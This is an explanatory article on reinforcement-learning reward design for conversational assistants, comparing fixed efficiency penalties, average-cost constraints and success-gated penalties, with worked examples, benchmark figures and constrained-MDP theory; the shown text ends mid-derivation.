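# Balancing task success and efficiency in assistant training: fixed weights, constraints and success-gated penalties

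## Task success, user effort and three ways to combine them

Assistants built on large language models do much of their work in conversation. To help someone return a shirt or book a car to the airport, an assistant looks up records, may ask the user a question or two, and then acts. Developers train these assistants partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many courses of action, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards those that scored well. The main part of the reward is for completing the user's task. Developers may also want the reward to fall as the conversation uses more tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), turns, tool calls or questions. They can subtract a penalty for this usage, set a limit on it, or penalise it only in conversations that succeed.

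The two aims conflict because the assistant sometimes needs information that takes the user effort to provide. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to return a shirt from last week's shopping, when the order history shows several and only the user knows which one. The benchmark contains 516 tasks in simulated everyday apps, each missing information that only the user has. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 41.8% of them, and 78.1% when it was given the user's private information at the start. An assistant that had learned to spare the user effort by never asking would fail many of these tasks.

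### Training on whole conversations

The *policy* is the assistant's rule for choosing its next message or action from the conversation so far. For a language model, that rule is the network itself, and training changes the network's parameters. A second language model, the *user simulator*, plays the user because practising on real people would be slow and expensive. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of simulated-user requests in one of its training runs at about four million.

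A training conversation starts from a user goal. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) takes its goals from WildChat, a collection of real chat logs, by having a language model summarise what each user wanted. The simulator writes the user's messages based on the goal, and the assistant sees only those messages. They alternate until the simulator ends the conversation or each side has written five messages. Two other language models then each score the transcript against the goal from 0 to 10, and the average is the reward. The whole conversation gets a single reward, so a wasteful question in the second exchange receives the same reward as a good answer in the fourth.

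UserRL is a suite of eight environments with simulated users and more rule-bound scoring. In TravelGym, the simulated traveller has preferences about flights, hotels and restaurants that the assistant must elicit before recommending anything. Recommending the best option earns 1.0, recommending an acceptable one earns 0.8, and a message that elicits a preference earns 0.2. In IntentionGym, the user makes a vague request with several details missing. A question that uncovers an important detail earns 1.0 and one that uncovers a minor detail earns 0.4, but a question that covers several details at once loses 0.2 for each extra detail. That deduction encourages the assistant to ask focused questions, but it also encourages it to ask more of them, which is presumably unintended.

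The UserRL environments can also apply a fixed penalty per step, but Qian and colleagues left it at zero and capped training conversations at 16 turns. They also tried a gentler incentive for speed, multiplying each turn's reward by 0.8 for every earlier turn, so that a reward on the sixth turn counted for about a third of its original value. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.565 across the eight environments with this discounting and 0.508 when the rewards were simply added up. With discounting, the model's last rewarded turn came slightly later on average (6.6 against 6.2), so the improvement did not come from cutting conversations short.

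Once the conversations have rewards, the training algorithm has to turn them into changes to the policy. Both research groups use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several complete conversations for the same task (eight in UserRL) and compares them with one another. A conversation's *group-normalised advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

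$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of conversation $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. Suppose six of eight conversations succeed, with a reward of 1, and two fail, with a reward of 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each success has an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. The update makes the assistant's tokens more probable in the successful conversations and less probable in the failures. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) excludes the user's words and the output of tools from this calculation because the assistant did not write them. Because the advantage measures only how a conversation compares with the others in its group, GRPO tends to run with many more samples per prompt than related methods, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning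 from Human Feedback* (2025). Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how strongly an efficiency penalty acts.

All of this relies on the simulator behaving something like a person, which it often doesn't. Phan and colleagues ran a fixed GPT-5.5 assistant on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real users, but in 82.4–84.4% of those where leading commercial models played the user. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant against a language model told to role-play a user. In a study with 283 people, that assistant beat the untrained version 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. An assistant trained against a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages won 58% of the time.

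Simulators can also underestimate how well a model does with people. When five doctoral students in computer science replaced the simulator in two of UserRL's guessing games, the trained models did better because the students volunteered hints. This result probably deserves less weight than the other two, since the students were playing a game and aren't typical customers. For efficiency, the particular worry is that a simulator that answers every question promptly and fully, and never shows fatigue, will make questions look more productive than they are with people.

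### What success alone leaves out

If all eight conversations in the earlier group had succeeded and the reward measured only success, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. Training would then not favor a three-turn booking over a thirteen-turn one.

*RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such successes can differ in the number of tool calls and messages they take. The benchmark has 58 ride-hailing tasks in Chinese, a simulated passenger, and 26 tools for actions such as finding addresses, estimating trips and making bookings. Twenty-four models attempted each task three times, and a panel of three other language models decided which attempts had succeeded. Human annotators also did each task in the assistant's role. The median number of tool calls and messages they needed became that task's reference, and anything above it counts as excess.

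Three of the successful runs show what excess looks like:

- Ministral 3B, booking a ride to a McDonald's, made 18 excess tool calls and no excess turns. It guessed wrongly at the location five times before using the destination it already had.
- Kimi K2.6, arranging an airport pickup, made one excess call and seven excess turns. The user twice told it to "handle it", and it still asked for the same address three times.
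- Qwen 3.7 Max, on an errand with several stops, had four excess calls and six excess turns. It asked again for a flight number after the user had left the decision to it, then cancelled and rebooked the first leg.

These are not freak cases. Of the 496 successful runs that went into the human comparisons, only 10.3% had no excess of either kind.

To measure the difference, Han and colleagues showed annotators pairs of successful runs on the same task and asked which was more efficient. They used the answers to fit a score that is 0 for a failed run and 1 for a success with no excess tool calls or turns. Each excess tool call multiplies the score by about 0.88, and each excess turn by about 0.78. On the 14 tasks held out from the fitting, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both succeeded 88.1% of the time, but their successful runs averaged 0.80 and 0.69, respectively. Over the full set of tasks,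 MiMo v2.5 Pro had the highest success rate of all 24 models but ranked tenth on the efficiency score.

The annotators compared successes only with other successes. Their choices can therefore indicate that an extra turn is about twice as bad as an extra tool call, but not how many turns a success is worth, and a training reward needs both. The score is also less reliable for tool calls than for turns. On held-out pairs that differed only in tool calls, annotators preferred the run with fewer calls exactly half the time. In one such pair, they preferred a sightseeing plan that took 28 calls, 18 of them to check travel time between stops, over one that took 20. The score matched the annotators on 90.6% of the pairs in which turns differed, though it did much worse when the gap was three turns or fewer.

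The same spread appears in tasks without a user. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that GPT-6.1 Sol solved in 3 steps and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 15. Only two steps in each run added new evidence.

*User effort* is narrower than total cost. It is the reading, typing, answering and waiting that a conversation requires of the user, and the number of questions measures it only roughly. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) count one unit of effort for every optional question, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking, such as asking a customer to confirm the only order they have ever placed. They then showed people pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. Excluding ties, people agreed with the measure about which conversation took more effort 75% of the time.

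An assistant can also ask too little of the user. In *EA-Bench*, Xu, Wan and Zhao (2026) gave assistants office tasks after removing facts or adding distracting or contradictory ones. In their failed attempts, all nine models asked the user, on average, for less information than the task required. On the easier tasks, 22.7% of the successful outputs under these conditions relied on something the assistant had not confirmed. A lucky guess like that earns the full success reward, and a penalty on questions strengthens the incentive to guess.

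### Three formulations

In what follows, $\tau$ is a conversation and $\pi$ is the policy that produced the assistant's side of it. The *success reward* $S(\tau)$ is the part of the reward that measures whether, or how well, the assistant completed the user's task. In the simplest case it is 1 or 0. $C(\tau)$ is the number of tokens, turns or questions in the conversation, or some mixture of these. The *efficiency penalty* is the part of the reward that falls as $C(\tau)$ rises, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the policy's conversations.

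The simplest approach subtracts the cost at a fixed rate:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,S(\tau) - w\,C(\tau)\,\big]$$

The *weight* $w$ is the amount of success reward subtracted for each unit of tokens or user effort. At a weight of 0.1 per thousand tokens, an extra thousand tokens must raise the chance of success by ten percentage points to offset the penalty. The CollabLLM training method includes a penalty of this form. Zhang and colleagues use the same expression to compare assistants, and interpret the weight as the amount of task reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of effort. They set it at 0.03 for illustration and say that the true value differs between users and that nobody knows it in advance.

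A developer who can't name an exchange rate may still know what is affordable. The second formulation asks for as much success as possible under a *limit* $L$ on average cost:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[S(\tau)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[C(\tau)\big] \le L$$

Training can enforce the limit through a *multiplier*, a coefficient on user effort that rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. The problem can also be reversed, so that training minimizes user effort while keeping success above a minimum. Because the limit applies to the average, some conversations may run long if others are short. Zhang and colleagues tested a stricter rule, a cap on the optional questions in each conversation. They applied it to finished models without further training. Once an assistant had used up its questions, the system refused any more and the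 assistant had to continue without them. In customer-service tasks, caps of one to three questions cut their measure of user effort by 36–73% and kept 86–94% of the task reward that the same models earned with unlimited questions.

The last formulation puts a *success gate* on the penalty, so that it applies only to conversations that succeed. With a success reward of 1 or 0,

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,S(\tau)\,\big(1 - w\,C(\tau)\big)\,\big]$$

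A failed conversation now scores zero however long it was, whereas under plain subtraction a quick failure scores higher than a slow one. RideWay's efficiency score has such a gate, although Han and colleagues built the score for evaluation. Liu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for the MiMo-V2.6 model also used the idea, penalising successful runs that went on too long.

### Four example policies

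A policy is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other available policy has a higher success rate with the same or less user effort, or requires less effort with the same or a higher success rate. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026) plots such frontiers for assistants, with user effort on one axis and task performance on the other. The table below gives an invented example that measures effort as the average number of tokens per conversation. Each policy completes more tasks than the one above it but uses more tokens, so all four are on the frontier.

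| Policy | What the assistant does | Success rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answers at once | 50% | 500 |
| B | Asks one question, then answers | 62% | 1,000 |
| C | Asks three questions, then answers | 80% | 1,500 |
| D | Holds a full dialogue | 86% | 3,000 |

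## Fixed weights: subtracting an efficiency penalty from the success reward

Developers subtracted a fixed penalty for length well before assistants ran on large language models. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) describes a telephone service that helped callers choose among about 150 venues in Cambridge, England. The system earned 20 points for a successful call and none for a failed one, and it lost 1 point for every turn. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking* (2020), dialogue systems usually combine a success reward with a turn penalty, on the assumption that shorter dialogues are better.

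### The weight as an exchange rate

Multiplying both numbers by the same amount doesn't change which policy is best, so +20 and −1 amount to a success reward of 1 and a weight of 0.05 per turn. If a change to the policy alters the success rate by $\Delta S$ and the average cost by $\Delta C$, it improves the total reward only when

$$\Delta S > w\,\Delta C$$

An extra turn must therefore raise the chance of success by more than five percentage points. Suppose the system could confirm the type of food before it searches. The confirmation is worth the extra turn if it prevents a failure in one call in ten. If it prevents only one in fifty, training will tend to remove it, and a few callers will hear about the wrong restaurants.

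The same arithmetic determines when a difficult call is worth continuing. A system that needs seven more turns should continue only if its chance of success is above 35%. A call that succeeds on its twenty-fifth turn scores −5, which is worse than a call that fails on its second turn.

When a task is hard, a fixed penalty per turn can leave a system earning only slightly more for attempting it than for giving up. In *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues gave +20 for success and −1 per turn. Their system for choosing laptops succeeded in 44.6% of simulated calls and took 7.5 turns on average, so its average reward was about 1.4, compared with −1 for giving up after one turn. They used the +20 and −1 weights "for consistency with previous work", called them unoptimised, and went on to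 search for better ones in each domain.

Ultes and colleagues also explain that a system has no reason to avoid irritating callers by repeating itself if success is weighted too heavily, provided the call ends well, and that it offers unsuitable options before finding out what the caller wants if success is weighted too lightly. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) reports the same two failures in a language model that solves maths problems with a simulated user. Rewarding efficiency alone produced the fewest turns but cut accuracy to 25.1%, because the model committed to an answer too early. Rewarding helpfulness alone produced the most turns, because the model asked unnecessary questions. The full method reached 34.0% accuracy with its stronger user simulator.

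### CollabLLM's reward

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) penalises tokens instead of turns. It trains Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to find out what users need before answering. In each training conversation, the user wants a document, a piece of code or the solution to a maths problem. GPT-4o-mini plays the user, with instructions to make vague requests at first and to avoid effort.

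In the notation of the previous section, the reward for a whole conversation is

$$R(\tau) = S(\tau) - \min\big[w\,C(\tau),\,1\big] + I(\tau)$$

The success reward $S(\tau)$ compares the final document, code or answer with a reference. $C(\tau)$ is the number of tokens, and the token penalty can't exceed 1. The last term, $I(\tau)$, is an interactivity score between 0 and 1 assigned by a language model judge. Under the judge's instructions, an assistant gets the top rating if it is "very engaging" and asks all the relevant questions, and the bottom rating if it asks few.

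With the interactivity score included, extra tokens raise the total reward if the combined gain in success and interactivity exceeds the token penalty. Asking a question can therefore raise the reward even when the answer doesn't help. Going from the lowest to the highest possible interactivity score adds as much reward as going from a wrong answer to a right one.

Wu and colleagues score each candidate reply before the conversation ends by simulating three continuations of up to two further turns and averaging the rewards. They call this limit on further turns the window. Without look-ahead, a clarifying question uses tokens with no visible benefit, because the better answer comes later. In one of their examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One candidate reply provides code immediately, based on several wrong assumptions, while the other asks what the user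 wants. Without look-ahead, both earn zero for success. With a window of two or three turns, the question scores much higher, because the simulated user's answer leads to code that passes the tests.

The rewards then feed into one of two training algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses their numerical values. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the model to favour the higher-scoring of two replies and ignores the size of the difference, so the token penalty matters only when it changes which reply scores higher.

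### What the weights imply

Wu and colleagues set the weight at 0.0001 per token for documents and 0.0005 for code and maths. At 0.0005, 100 extra tokens, about a short paragraph, reduce the reward by 0.05. If interactivity stays the same, they must raise the chance of success by five percentage points to offset that penalty. At 0.0001, they must raise it by one point. The old dialogue convention subtracted 0.05 for a whole turn.

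A difference of this size can change which policy earns the highest reward. The table at the end of the previous section lists four invented policies. If we ignore interactivity, a weight of 0.0005 gives the highest reward to A, which answers at once and succeeds half the time. A weight of 0.0001 gives it to C, which asks three questions and succeeds 80% of the time.

The penalty is also capped at 1, which it reaches at 2,000 tokens when the weight is 0.0005 per token. The untrained model averaged 3,400 tokens per maths conversation, so the typical conversation was already well past the cap, and shortening it to 2,400 tokens would not reduce the penalty.

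The problem gets worse as a conversation goes on, because the formula counts the whole conversation, including the part before the reply being scored. The synthetic maths conversations that Wu and colleagues generated for training averaged about five turns. If the untrained model's conversations were of similar length, it wrote about 670 tokens per turn and reached the cap by the end of the third turn. After that, every candidate reply would receive the same deduction, so the penalty would no longer favour shorter replies.

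Wu and colleagues don't make fully clear which tokens the penalty covers. They describe it as covering the tokens that "users read and write", which would include both sides of the conversation, but in their results they count only the tokens the assistant generated. If the penalty does include the user's messages, conversations reach the cap even sooner than these figures suggest. It would also penalize a word the user types as much as a word the user reads, although typing is presumably more work.

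Wu and colleagues chose the lower weight for documents because document lengths vary a lot and a larger weight could easily push the penalty to its cap. This concern is reasonable, but it applies at least as much to maths, which got the higher weight even though the untrained model used more tokens per conversation there (3,400, compared with 2,490 for documents). Their explanation doesn't include how much users mind reading the extra text.

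The public version of the method appears in verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for an open-source reinforcement-learning library. Shirley Wu, the paper's first author, is one of the recipe's two implementers. Its maths example uses weights of 1 for accuracy, 1 for interactivity and −0.0001 for tokens. The token weight is a fifth of the paper's, so a 3,400-token conversation loses 0.34 instead of 1. The recipe doesn't mention a cap, but a cap of 1 would take effect only at 10,000 tokens, so it would rarely matter. Users can "remove, add, or modify the weights depending on your task", but the recipe doesn't explain how to choose them.

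The cap is useful because it prevents a success from scoring below a failure when success is 1 or 0 and interactivity is equal. The longest success scores 0, and a failure scores 0 or less. The old dialogue reward didn't guarantee this. The assistant still has to trade off tokens against success, because it must decide whether to ask a question before it knows how the conversation will end.

### What CollabLLM achieved

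The table compares the untrained model with the version that Wu and colleagues trained by online DPO, in which the model being trained takes part in the simulated conversations. Success and interactivity are scored from 0 to 100.

| Task | Measure of success | Weight per token | Success | Assistant's tokens | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | BLEU | 0.0001 | 32.2 → 36.8 | 2,490 → 2,000 | 46 → 92 |
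| Code | Pass rate | 0.0005 | 9.3 → 13.0 | 1,590 → 1,310 | 22 → 52 |
| Maths | Accuracy | 0.0005 | 11.0 → 16.5 | 3,400 → 2,370 | 44 → 60 |

All three measures improved on all three tasks, so on these tests training reduced token use without lowering success. This was possible partly because the untrained model was wasteful, and a policy far from the Pareto frontier can improve success and efficiency at the same time. The trade-off set by the penalty weight starts to matter only once the easy savings are gone.

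Wu and colleagues' headline figures are average relative gains of 18.5% in task performance, 13.3% in efficiency and 46.3% in interactivity over a tougher comparison, the same untrained model with a prompt telling it to ask clarifying questions. The absolute gains in success were modest. In maths, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 16.5%, or eight more correct answers on 200 problems.

When the table's averages are put into the reward formula, interactivity makes the largest contribution to the improvement in every task. For documents, the better BLEU score added 0.046 to the reward, the saved tokens added 0.049, and the rise in interactivity added 0.46. For code, the corresponding figures were 0.037, 0.14 and 0.30. In maths, the average token counts before and after training were both above the cap, so saving 1,030 tokens would have added nothing if every conversation were of average length. Some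 conversations were surely shorter than 2,000 tokens, and the penalty still had an effect on those.

Wu and colleagues' ablations, which changed parts of the reward on the document task, don't separate these effects. They compared windows of one, two and three turns, and three rewards based only on the immediate reply: a helpfulness score, the success reward alone, and the success reward with efficiency and interactivity added. Looking further ahead generally helped, and they chose two turns to balance performance against compute. None of the comparisons varied the weight or removed the token penalty while keeping interactivity. The trained models may therefore have used fewer tokens mainly because they asked a question where the untrained model would have written a long wrong answer.

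There is some evidence that the penalty was too weak to prevent needless questions. Wu and colleagues gave the model trained on code a set of questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the untrained model, but also on 28% of the *unambiguous* ones, up from 10%. At 0.0005 per token, a 20-token clarifying question reduces the reward by as much as a one-percentage-point drop in success, and a slightly higher interactivity score would offset that. A method called PPP instead penalizes the questions themselves.

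The best evidence for CollabLLM is a study in which Wu and colleagues had 201 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of three assistants: the untrained model, the same model with the prompt to ask questions, or CollabLLM. CollabLLM's users spent 10.4% less time than those with the untrained model and 15.6% less than those with the prompted one. Participants had to complete at least eight exchanges, so the study could not measure whether an assistant could have finished in fewer.

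Wu and colleagues also report a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, because 56.9% of participants rated the quality of CollabLLM's document as "very good", compared with 39.3% for the untrained model. Average ratings differed much less. According to Microsoft's *CollabLLM* article, document quality was 0.12 points higher than with the best alternative, on a ten-point scale, and the rating of the interaction was 0.14 points higher. The time saved is probably more relevant to an efficiency penalty, and it was a respectable 129 seconds in a task that took 28 minutes on average, including breaks.

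The study is particularly valuable because CollabLLM was trained against a language model told to role-play a user. In an experiment by Suh and colleagues, training against this sort of simulator produced no improvement with real people. They found that the choice of simulator mattered most for open-ended work. On tasks drawn from real chat logs, an assistant trained against a simulator fine-tuned on people's messages met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements in creative writing, and 10.2 points more in editing, than one trained against a role-playing model. There was no significant difference in maths and coding. CollabLLM's gains on documents therefore most needed checking with people, and Wu and colleagues checked them. It is still unknown whether CollabLLM would save time for people using it for code or maths.

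### The same weight on different measures of success

A penalty weight is meaningful only relative to the success reward. In maths, an answer is right or wrong, so a five-point rise in the average means that five more users in a hundred get the right answer. For documents, CollabLLM measures success by BLEU, a score designed for machine translation that counts how many short runs of words a text shares with a reference, in this case a published article the simulated user has in mind. A five-point rise in BLEU means that the average draft shares somewhat more of its wording with that article, which a user might not notice.

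BLEU also varies over a much narrower range. A maths score can jump from 0 to 1 in a single step, but CollabLLM's document scores averaged between 32.2 and 38.5 out of 100 across all versions tested. Small differences in length can therefore outweigh large differences in quality. Suppose one document conversation ends with a BLEU score of 0.40 after 2,500 tokens, and another with 0.33 after 1,500. At a weight of 0.0001, the first gets a reward of 0.15 and the second 0.18. The worse draft gets the higher reward, even though the gap in BLEU is larger than the entire improvement from training. The cap keeps failures from outscoring successes in maths, but it doesn't prevent this reversal.

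The difference in reward scale between tasks is a better reason for a lower weight on documents than the one Wu and colleagues offer. In the training data their method generated, the average rewards of preferred and rejected replies differed by 0.066 for documents, 0.287 for code and 0.316 for maths. Dividing each gap by its task's weight gives about 660, 570 and 630 tokens. The fivefold lower weight on documents therefore roughly offset the smaller reward gap, so 600 tokens had about the same influence in each task. The comparison is partly circular, because the rewards already include the penalty, but it suggests that using 0.0005 everywhere would have made length far more important for documents than for maths.

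Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, used the same weight for every task. They adapted CollabLLM's document and maths tasks and added a third, in which the assistant questions a simulated patient and recommends treatment. Their score is the task's own measure minus a weight times the number of tokens the assistant writes, with no interactivity term. They give the weight as 0.000005, but the scores in their results table match a weight of 0.00005. For example, the untrained model solved 25.81% of the maths problems with 1,700 tokens and scored 17.29, so each 100 tokens lowered the score by half a percentage point.

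The missing factor of ten is enough to reverse some of Wang and colleagues' comparisons between ways of dividing a conversation's reward among its turns. With GRPO, using a language model as judge to divide the reward reached 30.62% accuracy with 1,600 tokens, while their own basic method reached 26.37% with 580. After subtracting a penalty of 0.00005 per token, their method leads by 23.5 to 22.6, but with a penalty of 0.000005 the judge method would lead by 29.8 to 26.1. The policies are the same in both cases, so their order depends only on whether 1,000 tokens are worth more or less than about four correct answers in a hundred.

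On the medical task, the penalty didn't make the assistant brief, and it shouldn't have. The untrained model wrote 280 tokens per conversation and scored 25.52 out of 100. After ordinary GRPO training, it wrote 940 and scored 66.41. The 660 extra tokens added 3.3 points to the penalty and came with a gain of 41. Even at CollabLLM's weight of 0.0005, they would have added 33 points, which is still less than the gain.

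The overall scores are much closer on the document task. Ordinary GRPO produced a BLEU score of 39.33 with 360 tokens, and a version of Wang and colleagues' method produced 42.78 with 980. The longer conversations gain 3.45 points of BLEU and lose 3.1 to the penalty on the extra 620 tokens, so they finish 0.35 points ahead. In maths, that margin would mean an extra correct answer for about one user in 300, whereas here it means the document is slightly more similar to an article the user never sees.

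## What a weighted sum and a hard limit can each achieve

The four invented policies from the first section show what a developer gets by changing the weight and what a limit would give instead. Policy A answers at once (50% success, 500 tokens on average), B asks one question (62%, 1,000), C asks three (80%, 1,500) and D holds a full dialogue (86%, 3,000). We assume that training always finds the policy with the highest average reward.

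### The policies a weight can select

If $w$ is the weight per 1,000 tokens, A scores $0.50 - 0.5w$, B scores $0.62 - w$, C scores $0.80 - 1.5w$ and D scores $0.86 - 3w$. The highest score at each weight is in bold.

| Weight per 1,000 tokens | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.77 | **0.80** |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.52 | **0.65** | 0.56 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.42 | **0.50** | 0.26 |
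| 0.30 | **0.35** | 0.32 | **0.35** | −0.04 |
| 0.50 | **0.25** | 0.12 | 0.05 | −0.64 |

D completes six more tasks in a hundred than C but uses 1,500 more tokens, so it is best only at weights below 0.04. C completes thirty more tasks in a hundred than A but uses 1,000 more tokens, so it beats A at any weight below 0.30. Above 0.30, A is best.

A developer could therefore raise the weight almost sixfold, from 0.05 to 0.29, and see no change in behaviour. Raising it further to 0.31 would remove all three questions and cut the success rate from 80% to 50%.

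No weight makes B the best choice. It beats A only at weights below 0.24 and beats C only at weights above 0.36. This happens because the first question adds 12 points of success for 500 tokens, while the next two add 18 points for another 500. Real questions can follow this pattern. For example, knowing the pickup address may not help an assistant much with booking a ride until it also knows the destination and the time.

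On a graph of success against tokens, a straight line from A to C passes through 65% at 1,000 tokens, three points above B. Choosing the best policy for a given weight is like lowering a straight line with that slope until it touches one of the points. The line can touch A, C or D first, but never B. The policies it can touch form the *convex hull*, which Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) define in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* as the set of policies that are best for some choice of weights. They note that this set can leave out policies on the Pareto frontier. In their example, a mine owner can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with smaller amounts of both. The owner may want the mixed site because it partly satisfies two clients, yet no pair of mineral prices makes it the most valuable.

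This complaint about weighted sums dates back to at least 1997, when Das and Dennis wrote about their drawbacks for optimisation in general. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues took up the subject for reinforcement learning in *On the Limitations of Scalarisation for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning of Pareto Fronts* (2008). "Scalarisation" means turning several measures into a single number.

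### The best policy under a limit

Suppose the developer drops the weight and instead requires an average of at most 1,000 tokens. C and D exceed this limit, and B is the best of the remaining policies, with 62% success. But the limit applies to the average over all conversations, so the assistant could follow A in half of them and C in the other half. It would then average 1,000 tokens and complete 65% of tasks.

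This is a *mixture* of policies. The assistant picks A or C at random at the start of each conversation and uses that policy throughout. If the developer accepts mixtures, B is no longer on the Pareto frontier, because the mixture completes more tasks with the same number of tokens.

| Limit on average tokens | Best single policy | Best policy with mixtures | Multiplier per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
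| 750 | A, 50% | 75% A and 25% C, 57.5% | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | B, 62% | 50% A and 50% C, 65% | 0.30 |
| 1,250 | B, 62% | 25% A and 75% C, 72.5% | 0.30 |
| 1,500 | C, 80% | C, 80% | 0.04 to 0.30 |
| 2,250 | C, 80% | 50% C and 50% D, 83% | 0.04 |
| 4,000 | D, 86% | D, 86% | 0 |

The multiplier is the weight at which the policies in the mixture tie. It is also the rate at which success would rise if the limit were loosened, which is 30 percentage points per 1,000 additional tokens around a limit of 1,000. Many different weights lead to policy C, and many different limits have the multiplier 0.30. A developer can use a weight to set the penalty per token and find out afterwards how many tokens the assistant uses, or use a limit to set the number of tokens and find out the corresponding penalty.

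The difference matters when the mix of tasks changes. Suppose half of all conversations are simple lookups that always succeed in 200 tokens, and the rest are tasks like those in the example. If the overall average is limited to 1,000 tokens, the harder tasks can average 1,800. The best policy then uses C for 80% of the harder tasks and D for 20%, with 81% success. If only a tenth of conversations are lookups, the harder tasks can average only 1,090 tokens. The best policy then uses A for about 41% of them and C for the rest, and success falls to 68%. Users with hard tasks get worse results because other users asked fewer easy questions. With a weight of 0.1 instead of a limit, the best policy would be C in both cases.

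Without limits, some policy is best from every starting state, but under a limit the best policy can depend on how often each starting state occurs. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) illustrates this with a two-state process.

Some developers won't want a mixture. Two users with the same request would have a 50% or an 80% chance of success depending on a coin toss, which may be unfair. Roijers and colleagues think it may be inappropriate to choose a patient's treatment this way, and Szepesvári expects problems with accountability and reproducibility if "a dice decides" what each customer sees. Alternating between A and C would remove the randomness, but users would still be treated unequally.

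Ruling out randomness lowers success from 65% to 62% in the example, and it can also make a suitable policy much harder to find. Szepesvári explains that even checking whether some deterministic policy, one that never randomises, meets a given set of limits is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. If randomised policies are allowed, the problem becomes a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

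### Constrained decision processes and the multiplier

The theory behind the table treats the conversation as a *Markov decision process*, which has states, actions, and probabilities for the state that follows each action. For an assistant, the state is the conversation so far, the action is its next message or tool call, and the reply from the user or the tool produces the next state. A *constrained* Markov decision process replaces the usual single reward with several quantities, each totalled over the conversation, and the policy must maximise one total while keeping the others within limits. The standard reference is Altman's textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, first published in 1999.

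In the notation of the first section, the *Lagrangian* combines average success and average cost by charging for any cost above the limit $L$ and giving credit for any cost below it:

$$J(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[S(\tau)] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[C(\tau)] - L\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

For any fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the term $\lambda L$ does not depend on the policy, so maximising $J$ is the same as training with a weight of $\lambda$.

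The *dual function* is the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy reaches at a given multiplier:

$$d(\lambda) = \max_\pi J(\pi, \lambda)$$

This value is never below the best success rate possible under the limit, because a policy that respects the limit loses nothing in the Lagrangian and may gain credit for unused tokens. The *dual problem* is to find the multiplier that makes $d(\lambda)$ as small as possible. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, measured in thousands, the four policies give

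$$d(\lambda) = \max\{\,0.50 + 0.5\lambda,\;\; 0.62,\;\; 0.80 - 0.5\lambda,\;\; 0.86 - 2\lambda\,\}$$

At a multiplier of zero, D has the highest value, 0.86. D's value falls quickly as the multiplier rises, and C's becomes the highest at a multiplier of 0.04. C's value then falls until it meets A's at a multiplier of 0.30. Above 0.30, A has the highest value, which rises with the multiplier. The highest value is therefore at its minimum, 0.65, when the multiplier is 0.30.

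The best single policy reaches only 0.62, which leaves a *duality gap* of three percentage points. The mixture of A and C reaches 0.65 and closes the gap.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that this happens in general if the policy may randomise, the rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within the limits. The result isn't obvious, because average success can rise and fall irregularly as the probabilities in a policy change. The proof uses the fact that if one policy is best under a limit of 500 tokens and another under 1,500, some policy achieves the average of their success rates with the average of their token counts. The graph of the best success rate against the limit is therefore concave, meaning it never bends upward, and a standard theorem then rules out a duality gap.

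They conclude that weights and limits "trace the same Pareto front". They also say that the relationship between a weight and its corresponding limit isn't simple, and the table supports this.

The condition that some policy must be strictly within the limits is called Slater's condition. In the example, it requires a limit above 500 tokens. At exactly 500, only A complies, and any multiplier of 0.30 or more solves the dual problem. Below 500, no policy complies, and $d(\lambda)$ keeps falling as the multiplier rises. A training method that raises the multiplier whenever the assistant exceeds the limit would then keep raising it forever, so it is worth checking before training that the limit is achievable.

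When the gap is zero, the best policy $\pi^*$ and the best multiplier $\lambda^*$ also satisfy a condition called *complementary slackness*:

$$\lambda^*\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[C(\tau)] - L\big) = 0$$

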